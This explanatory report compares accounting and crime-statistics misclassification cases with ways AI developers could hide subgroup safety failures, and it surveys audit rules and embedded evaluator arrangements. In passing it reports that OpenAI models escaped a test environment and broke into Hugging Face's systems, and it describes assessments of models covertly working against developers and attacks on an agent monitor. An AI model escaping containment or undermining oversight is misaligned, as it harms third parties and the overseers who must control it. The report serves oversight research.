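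The details come from *In the Matter of Archer-Daniels-Midland Company, Vince Macciocchi, and Ray Young* (2026), an order settling a case brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates company reporting. The company and the two executives neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### Profits moved between divisions

ADM reports its profits for three divisions, which accountants call segments. Two of them, Carbohydrate Solutions and Ag Services & Oilseeds, handle and process crops. The third, Nutrition, makes ingredients for food and animal feed. Nutrition was the smallest, but ADM promoted it to investors as an important source of growth. From 2020, ADM repeatedly told them that Nutrition's operating profit could grow by 15% to 20% a year.

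The segments regularly sell to one another, and ADM told investors that it recorded these sales at roughly market prices. But when Nutrition was about to miss a target, executives looked for ways to lower the prices it paid other segments, sometimes after the sales had taken place. A $20.7 million rebate from another segment moves that amount of profit to Nutrition and leaves ADM's total profit unchanged.

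| Year | Moved to Nutrition | How | Nutrition's reported profit growth | Growth without the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $4.7 million | Rebates from Carbohydrate Solutions | 23% | – |
| 2021 | $20.7 million | Rebate from Ag Services and Oilseeds on white flake, a crop product | 20% | 17% |
| 2022 | $9.1 million | Fertiliser rebate and backdated white flake prices | 7% | 5% |

The 2021 transfer mattered most, because Nutrition would otherwise have missed its 20% target.

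The SEC had internal messages that showed intent, which the outsiders who checked Tesla's figures lacked. Vince Macciocchi, Nutrition's president, disliked calling the 2021 adjustment a rebate because it "Sounds like AS&O is giving us a gift". Vikram Luthar, Nutrition's finance chief, replied that he was calling it "risk sharing". The SEC found that Macciocchi committed fraud, but that Ray Young, then the whole company's finance chief, was only negligent in approving the transfers.

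Executives in the segments that lost profit had a reason to object, but ADM's bonus plans weakened it. In 2020 and 2021, bonuses across the company depended partly on Nutrition's growth, so they could also gain from helping Nutrition. In 2022, one of them told Macciocchi that "the charitable bank is closed", but ADM still made two more transfers that year.

ADM announced an internal investigation in January 2024, withdrew its forecast for Nutrition and put Luthar on leave. Its share price fell 24% on the next trading day. The SEC doesn't explain in the order what first alerted the company. ADM later corrected its segment figures and paid a $40 million penalty. Macciocchi and Young paid about $529,000 and $651,000, including returned gains and interest. DTN's *ADM Pays $40 Million in SEC Settlement* (2026) reports that the SEC filed a separate fraud complaint against Luthar.

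An audit of total profit couldn't have exposed the transfers, because the total was right. The evidence against the breakdown was in the original sales agreements between the segments, which contained no terms for these rebates. ADM also had nothing to show that it would have offered them to an outside customer. In 2019, because of the rebates, Carbohydrate Solutions sold one product to Nutrition below cost.

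### When a small error matters to one segment

The transfers were small even relative to Nutrition. Growth of 20% instead of 17% means ADM overstated the segment's 2021 profit by only about 3%. Many auditors start with a tolerance of 5%, so the error could have passed even with that tolerance applied to Nutrition alone.

The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) warns against relying only on such percentages. It accepts a 5% threshold as a first step, but considers an error material if a reasonable person would probably find it important. A small error may qualify if it hides a change in a trend or a failure to meet expectations, or if it increases managers' pay. An error is also more likely to be material if it concerns a small segment that management has presented as important to future profits. ADM's 2021 transfer involved such a segment.

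The SEC staff also want auditors to consider each error separately as well as the combined effect. ADM's errors cancel out across the company, but they overstated one segment's profit by $20.7 million and understated another's by the same amount. The bulletin is staff guidance rather than a formal rule, though the accounting firm Deloitte quotes its passage on segments in *4.10 Materiality Considerations in Segment Disclosure*.

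The same reasoning would help the auditor assess the hypothetical AI developer whose omission of 50 failures was within the auditor's tolerance. If the developer had promised to keep the failure rate for minors below 13%, publishing 12.5% instead of the true 15% would clearly be a material error.

### Ordinary costs labelled as one-offs

Companies can also mislead investors by moving expenses between categories. Analysts often ignore one-off costs, such as closing a factory, when they judge how well a business is doing. A manager can therefore make the business look healthier, without changing net income, by labelling ordinary costs as one-offs. The food company Borden, for example, included $192 million of marketing expenses in a restructuring charge.

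McVay (2006), in *Earnings Management Using Classification Shifting*, looked for this practice in 76,901 sets of annual results. McVay predicted each company's core profit, which excludes one-off costs, from its previous profit, its sales growth and several other figures. If managers were relabelling ordinary costs as one-off, core profit should be higher than predicted in years with large one-off costs, then fall back the next year when the ordinary costs returned.

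The data showed both patterns. McVay estimated that 2.2% of the reported one-off costs were really ordinary costs, an average of $287,000 per company per year. For fast-growing companies that had barely met analysts' forecasts, the estimate was as high as 16.2%. McVay also read the accounts behind 190 of the results and found the pattern only for costs that managers could easily relabel, not for losses on property or the sale of assets.

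However, the main result depends on how the model accounts for poor performance. McVay used accruals, the difference between a company's profit and its cash flow, as one sign of poor performance. But accruals can include one-off costs, which might bias the estimate. When McVay left accruals out, the estimate changed from 2.2% to minus 17.4%, the opposite of what relabelling would produce. McVay thinks companies with large one-off costs were doing so badly that it hid the effect.

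Abdalla and Clubb (2024), in *Classification shifting using income-decreasing special items*, tested this with an improved model, found strong evidence of relabelling, and rejected the idea that including accruals had caused the bias. Stecher and Penno (2019), in *A Theory of Classification*, raise a more basic objection by showing that the same patterns can arise when managers honestly use the categories to tell investors which costs will last.

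These studies are therefore much weaker evidence of manipulation than the messages at ADM. McVay's method also can't identify particular offenders, because one-off costs explained only 0.03% of the variation in unexpected core profit. The second source was each company's accounts for the following year. An audit of net income would have found nothing, and McVay suggests auditors may check the categories less carefully because mistakes there don't change net income.

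### Serious assaults recorded as minor ones

The Los Angeles police also put cases in the wrong categories, but they kept written descriptions that others could check. Under FBI rules, an assault is "aggravated" if the attacker uses or threatens to use a dangerous weapon, causes a serious injury or intends to cause one. Aggravated assaults count towards the city's figures for serious crime, but other assaults, called "simple" assaults, do not.

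In August 2014, the Los Angeles Times reported in *LAPD Misclassified Nearly 1,200 Crimes* that the police had recorded nearly 1,200 violent crimes as minor offences in the year to September 2013. One was a beating in which the attacker used a weapon and caused serious injuries. According to KABC's *LAPD misclassified 1000+ crime statistics in 2012-13* (2014), correcting the errors would have raised the count of aggravated assaults by 14% and of violent crimes by 7%. DNAinfo (2015) reports that the newspaper later found about 14,000 such errors between 2005 and 2012.

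The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Crime Classification Practices* (2015) covered 2008 to 2014 and used a stratified sample. The police database had separate codes for details such as choking or stabbing. The inspector general's staff used these codes to find about 2,500 cases a year that looked like aggravated assaults but were classified as lesser offenses. They drew 2,345 cases from this group and 1,550 from the remaining simple assaults, then compared the description in each available report with its category.

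They estimated that about 9% of simple assaults should have been classified as aggravated. Because there were three to four times as many simple assaults as aggravated ones, these errors, along with a few cases from other categories, came to about 3,700 aggravated assaults a year. The true number was therefore about 36% higher than the police had reported. Police audits found that about 6% of the recorded aggravated assaults should have been in a lesser category, which reduces the net undercount to about 30%.

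KCRW's *LAPD Misclassifying Violent Crimes* argues that the police were trying to make the city look safer, citing the Times's finding that few errors made it look more dangerous. But ordinary office routines could also produce one-sided errors. Officers titled their reports based on California law, and clerks then converted the titles into FBI categories. Between 2008 and 2013, more than three-quarters of reports on domestic violence and child abuse didn't specify whether the assault was simple or aggravated, and clerks often chose "simple" by default.

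The rules were also confusing. About 36% of the errors involved strangulation or the display of a weapon. The FBI's manual didn't mention strangulation. It did count displaying a weapon as aggravated assault, but the police generally had not. In a police survey, about 70% of the staff interviewed had received little or no training in the FBI's rules.

The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General attributed most of the errors to such problems. The Long Beach Post reports that a Los Angeles police captain later accused the department of covering up the true rate of violent crime, but the accusation alone doesn't prove a cover-up. It also reports that police in nearby Long Beach accidentally counted too many serious assaults after misinterpreting the FBI's definition. Error is the best-supported explanation for most of the Los Angeles undercount, though some officers may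 have downgraded crimes deliberately.

Someone had to read the descriptions of the assaults to find the problem, because auditing the total number or recounting the aggravated ones from the database would not have revealed it.

Because the error rate was fairly steady, the police had reported the trend in aggravated assaults accurately. The reported trend became misleading when they began to fix their records. Police figures showed a 27% rise in aggravated assaults for 2015, but the inspector general's staff put it at 13% after correcting for the earlier errors. An AI developer that improves its labels could also appear to have a sudden safety problem unless it recalculates its older figures.

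### Columbia's two accounts of its spending

Thaddeus (2022), in *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia’s U.S. News Ranking*, found another case in which the total matched but the breakdown was false or at least doubtful. Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia University, wanted to know how Columbia had reached joint second place in a popular ranking by U.S. News & World Report. The ranking relied heavily on data supplied by the universities.

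Columbia reported the same total spending for the 2019–20 financial year, $5,037,252,000, to the government and in its financial statements, but it divided that total very differently in each.

| Spending, in billions of dollars | Report to the government | Financial statements |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 3.13 | 2.06 |
| Research | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Patient care | no entry | 1.22 |
| Running buildings, depreciation and interest | no entry | 0.65 |
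| Everything else | 1.15 | 0.45 |
| Total | 5.04 | 5.04 |

U.S. News used the government figures and rewarded universities for spending more per student. It counted all spending on instruction, but counted research spending only in proportion to the share of students who were undergraduates, about a third at Columbia. Thaddeus concluded that Columbia had reported much of its spending on patient care as instruction.

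The two documents follow different accounting rules, which could explain part of the gap. Columbia must have included building costs, depreciation and interest under other headings in its government report. But even putting all $0.65 billion of these costs under instruction would account for only about 60% of the difference. New York University spent far more on patient care, $6.77 billion, yet its figures for instruction were similar in both documents, at $1.79 billion and $1.96 billion.

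Thaddeus also compared other figures in the ranking with Columbia's own records.

| Measure | Columbia's figure in the ranking | Thaddeus's figure | Second source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with fewer than 20 students | 82.5% | 62.7% to 66.9% | Online class directory |
| Full-time faculty with the highest degree in their field | 100% | at most 96% | College bulletin and staff counts |
| Faculty who are full-time | 96.5% | 74.1% | Report to the government |
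| Students per faculty member | 6 | 8 to 11 | Enrolment and staff counts |

The range for class sizes is a practical example of the bounds on subgroup counts. Thaddeus didn't know which of 939 advanced classes included undergraduates, so he calculated the percentage once with all of these classes and once with none. Columbia's figure was far outside the range.

Columbia gave U.S. News and the government similar figures for full-time faculty, 1,601 and 1,583 respectively, but very different figures for part-time faculty, 173 and 1,662. Checking only the full-time figures would have missed the discrepancy.

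Columbia's provost, Mary Boyce, announced a review and withheld the university's data from the next ranking. According to The Harvard Crimson, Columbia fell to 18th place and acknowledged that it had "miscalculated" some figures. All the discrepancies Thaddeus found had favoured Columbia. That pattern is suspicious, but he had no internal messages showing that anyone had falsified the data.

One misleading figure resulted from the ranking's rules, not from an error by Columbia. The rules left transfer students out of graduation rates, although they made up more than 30% of Columbia's new undergraduates. Among students who started in 2012–13, 96% of non-transfer students graduated within six years, compared with 85% of transfer students. Including both groups would have lowered Columbia's rate to 92% and its place on that measure from 6th to 26th. An auditor who checked the 96% against the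 ranking's rules would have found it correct.

### Labels without double-entry books

Companies keep double-entry books, which record where every amount comes from and where it goes. ADM therefore couldn't raise Nutrition's profit without recording a matching loss in another segment, and its staff had to write a justification that investigators could later compare with the sales agreements. An AI developer that relabels 280 failed conversations with minors as adult chat may leave no such trace, because it could overwrite the old labels.

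The Los Angeles police had a similar weakness. Older changes of category often lacked a form explaining who had authorised them or why, and the inspector general recommended a better system for tracking changes. An AI developer could keep a permanent log of label changes, which would expose relabelling done after the results were known, but not labels that were wrong from the start.

AI developers also lack settled categories. ADM reported the same three segments throughout the years in question, and the FBI's crime-reporting programme dates from 1930, though the police were still unsure how to record strangulation under its categories. AI developers define their own categories and can change them between reports, as Anthropic did with its tests on influence operations. An auditor may therefore struggle to prove a label wrong when the developer can point to its own definition.

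The method used in Los Angeles should work well for AI, because developers often have a transcript of each conversation. An auditor could search the conversations labelled as adult chat for mentions of homework or school, then read a sample of those and a smaller sample of the rest. A transcript is better evidence than a police report in one respect, because it contains what the user and the model wrote rather than an officer's account of what happened, though it may not contain the user's age.

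## What audit rules and agreements cover

Auditors can search transcripts for mislabelled minors only if a law or contract gives them access. The table compares three sets of rules for AI developers with one for online platforms and one for employers that use hiring software.

| Rules | Breakdown required | Outside check | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Test results by model version and test setting, for the regulator | Outsiders run their own tests, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
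| California's SB 53 | None | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | None | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU Digital Services Act | Accuracy of automated moderation, by language | Annual audit | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| New York City's hiring-algorithm law | Selection rates by sex, race and combinations of the two | Annual audit | $500, then $1,500 per violation |

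### Laws for AI developers

The EU code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Before releasing a model that could pose large-scale risks, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report with all the test results relevant to those risks. The report has to show how scores compare across model versions and test settings. This is the closest any of the three AI rules comes to requiring a breakdown, but it doesn't require one by user group.

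The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples show a regulator what a test looks like but are too few to check the grading. If 10% of a test's cases have the wrong grade, five random cases have only a 41% chance of including at least one of them.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code also requires qualified outsiders to test the model. A developer can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer searches for suitable evaluators and finds none. The outsiders produce their own results, and nobody has to recompute the developer's. Under the AI Act, a developer that gives the regulator false or misleading information risks the fine in the table.

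California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. The report summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent of outside involvement, which can be none. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

However, the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The hypothetical developer's false 1% failure rate for minors would probably fall outside the ban, because the harm is spread over many separate conversations. Consumer protection law might still apply, as it did to Meta in New Mexico.

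New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law, with higher penalties for repeat violations. Neither state requires an audit, but according to Charnock and colleagues, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's safety requirements. An auditor could confirm, without recalculating any failure rates, that a developer had published and followed its safety framework.

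### Annual audits of online platforms

The Digital Services Act comes much closer to a subgroup audit. Very large platforms must pay for a yearly independent audit that covers their transparency reports, including the accuracy figures by language. The European Commission's audit rules require auditors to consider relevant divisions of the data and particular groups, such as minors, when they choose a sample. A negative conclusion on one obligation makes the whole audit opinion negative, even if the platform does well on the others.

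The auditor sets the tolerance for each obligation and has to explain it. Whether the auditor applies that tolerance to a total or to each part can matter as much as its size. At 5%, the accountants' usual starting point, Facebook's and Instagram's counts of moderation decisions for late 2025 would each fail a comparison with the EU database, but Meta's combined count would pass. Meta can't benefit from this because each large platform has its own audit.

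The audits haven't made the platforms' figures consistent. The eight largest social media platforms had each had two annual audits when TikTok and YouTube published reports for late 2025 with figures that differed greatly from those in the database. An auditor can confirm that a platform published every figure the law requires without checking those figures against a second source.

### New York City's compulsory subgroup audits

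New York City has enforced its hiring-algorithm law since July 2023. An employer that uses software to screen candidates needs an independent audit from the past year and must publish a summary of it. The auditor calculates the share of applicants the software selected for each sex, for each of seven racial and ethnic categories, and for all 14 combinations. The auditor then divides each share by the highest one in its set to get an *impact ratio*. If the software selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6.

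The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the software, although it might face a discrimination claim under other laws.

Auditors may leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must justify the omission and still publish the category's selection rate and number of applicants. Under the same rule, an AI developer could omit the comparison between a small group of minors and adults but would have to publish the minors' 15% failure rate. This is a sensible compromise because readers get the figure along with a warning that it rests on few cases.

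The rules on pooling are weaker. Several employers can share one audit of the same software if each has contributed its own data or has never used the software. Suppose two employers each have 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. One selects 50% of the men and 30% of the women, and the other does the reverse. Each has an impact ratio of 0.6, but in the pooled data both sexes have a selection rate of 40% and the ratio is 1. An AI developer that pooled data from all its API customers could hide differences between customers in the same way, without altering any record.

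Enforcement has been poor. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported on how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints but had received only two in two years. When the auditors made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, staff misdirected 75% of them.

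Complaints are a bad way to find missing breakdowns. A rejected applicant doesn't see how the software treated everyone else, and a parent whose child gets a harmful answer from a chatbot can't tell whether that happens to 1% of children or 15%.

### Levels of assurance

No law yet specifies how sceptical an AI auditor should be of the company's own evidence. Brundage and colleagues designed four assurance levels to fill that gap. Auditors mostly draw conclusions about one system at the lower levels, and at the higher levels they examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for all frontier developers and want the most advanced developers to reach the second soon, which would give auditors more non-public information.

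The levels measure how much an auditor has to trust the company, not how finely the auditor divides the results. A second-level audit could confirm only a total, while a first-level audit could check every subgroup using the company's labels. That check would catch arithmetic errors in the breakdown but not deliberate relabelling.

They also propose that auditors state the conditions under which a finding is valid, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. This would help when the mix of users changes. For example, an auditor who confirmed a 1% failure rate when minors made up 2% of use could specify that the figure expires if minors' share passes 3%.

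### METR's access at Anthropic

METR's access at Anthropic is the deepest so far. It began with a pilot in March 2026, in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the pilot uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The same month, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6. METR read the unredacted version and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria.

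In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that this access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries about architecture leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team sees.

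The exception for customer data matters most for subgroup breakdowns. If customer data includes users' conversations, METR can examine failure rates on Anthropic's own tests but can't check how often the model fails minors, or any other group, in real use.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, although it had kept that right for the October review of its risk report. It can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

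So far, only METR has this top tier of access. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish without approval. Those in the bottom tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the bottom tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If it found a misleading breakdown there, Anthropic could stop it from publishing the finding.

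The right to challenge redactions covers only material that Anthropic removes from a document. It doesn't cover evidence that a developer never included. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* of Anthropic's February risk report, METR had access to five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The draft and the answers are more useful for finding omissions, because Anthropic didn't write them for the public.

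### Four assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

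| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | One run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is not yet final |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; it can't publish results about internal-only models |
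| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

None of the four has the task of checking a published breakdown. Transluce's task comes closest, because a gap in test coverage is a subgroup with no figure. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed.

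The limits on talking to employees would make manipulation especially hard to prove. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. At ADM, internal messages were the evidence that executives had moved profits on purpose. An assessor under these terms might notice odd labels at OpenAI but would struggle to find out who chose them and why.

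OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

The redaction terms in OpenAI's pilot with Apollo Research are better than the access terms. OpenAI can remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions, and can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the limits of Apollo's work an essential part of the pilot.

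OpenAI can also withhold information from the assessors themselves. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) lists the permitted grounds in Apollo's case as technical infeasibility, security risks and the protection of intellectual property. Limited access also hampered an earlier investigation. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI after its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues write that the investigators couldn't query the model involved. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

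### Apollo's complaint

Apollo complained publicly less than three weeks after the announcement. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while talks continued. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports Chen as saying that the evaluators had OpenAI's largest training run yet, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

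The two statements are partly compatible, because Chen disputed that one run of reinforcement learning was the full scope of access but didn't deny that access currently centres on it. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell whether Apollo has reached a firm limit or is early in a longer negotiation.

What Apollo agreed to assess is much easier to establish. It planned to test four claims:

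- Training did not give models an incentive to undermine their developers' control.
- Strong tests do not provoke such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during OpenAI's internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Data from one run could help with the first claim and perhaps the last. It can't establish what models did during internal use, and it is weak evidence about runs with different rewards. OpenAI had announced access to more than one model, "selected public and unreleased models", for the first stage alone. If Apollo gets data from only one run, even OpenAI's own announcement supports Meinke's complaint.

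Nightingale reached a similar view in a memo, calling the access insufficient for the claims Apollo is supposed to assess and predicting that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. An inconclusive report would still be more honest than a favourable report on one training run that readers took as a verdict on all of them. In this case the developer chose the run, which is also a subgroup.

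### The case for checking only totals

Auditors are scarce. If a regulator has enough of them to check either the overall figures of ten developers or every subgroup figure from one, checking the overall figures may well do more good. A developer can also report a total without personal details about its users. To report on minors, it has to ask users their ages or guess them from their conversations, and both methods create sensitive records it might not otherwise hold.

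Small groups also produce false alarms. If an auditor runs independent tests on 20 subgroups that all meet the standard, and each test has a 2.5% chance of wrongly flagging its subgroup, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. A newspaper is more likely to report the alarm than the 19 other results. A developer that expects this may collect fewer labels.

A table of which kinds of biological questions most often get past a model's safeguards would help attackers by showing them where to start. Breakdowns by customer or product can reveal trade secrets. Both kinds of sensitive information are hard to separate from information about safety. A person familiar with the labs' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, CNA reports.

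These are good reasons not to publish every breakdown, but much weaker reasons to leave them all unchecked, because an auditor can verify a table without publishing it. METR already sees far more sensitive material at Anthropic than failure rates for 16 policy areas. It could confirm privately that those rates are correct and that none exceeds a stated limit, without revealing to attackers which area was weakest.

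The workload isn't a decisive objection to auditing a short list of subgroups either. The worked audit plan for three subgroups needed 1,215 conversations, which one person could read in about 13 working days at five minutes each. By comparison, Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. For 100 subgroups, the plan would need 75,000 conversations, because more tests also require a larger sample from each subgroup. Reading them would take one person about 780 working days, or roughly three years, so the workload is a sound objection to auditing everything.

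Privacy is the most serious objection. It doesn't apply to a developer's own test prompts, because no customer wrote them, so it can't justify leaving results by language or policy area unchecked. But it does apply to real conversations, and even METR's terms exclude customer data. An auditor could partly solve this by having the developer's staff remove names and other identifying details from a random sample. The staff would then control what the auditor sees, a problem that sealed samples and outside records are meant to prevent.

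### The case for checking subgroups

The risk to a particular person is seldom the same as the average across all users. A school choosing a chatbot needs the failure rate for minors, and a total drawn mostly from adults' conversations is almost no help in estimating it. If auditors check only totals, developers also know that nobody will check the subgroup figures. ADM's executives could raise one division's profit because the company's total stayed the same.

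The laws for platforms and employers show that compulsory breakdowns are possible, but also how such rules fail in practice. Snapchat didn't generally track the language of its content, so it couldn't report accuracy by language. New York City required detailed tables from employers, but its own department missed most of the potential violations that the comptroller found. A similar rule for AI developers would need an agency that compares published tables with other records instead of waiting for complaints.

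Even with that agency, the developer could influence the result by choosing the subgroups. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to define their own measures, not just validate the ones a company has selected. But if every auditor chose different subgroups, nobody could compare developers or follow one developer over time. A rule could fix a few subgroups for everyone, such as minors and the main languages, and let the auditor add several more. The developer shouldn't learn which subgroups the auditor is adding until it has handed over the records.
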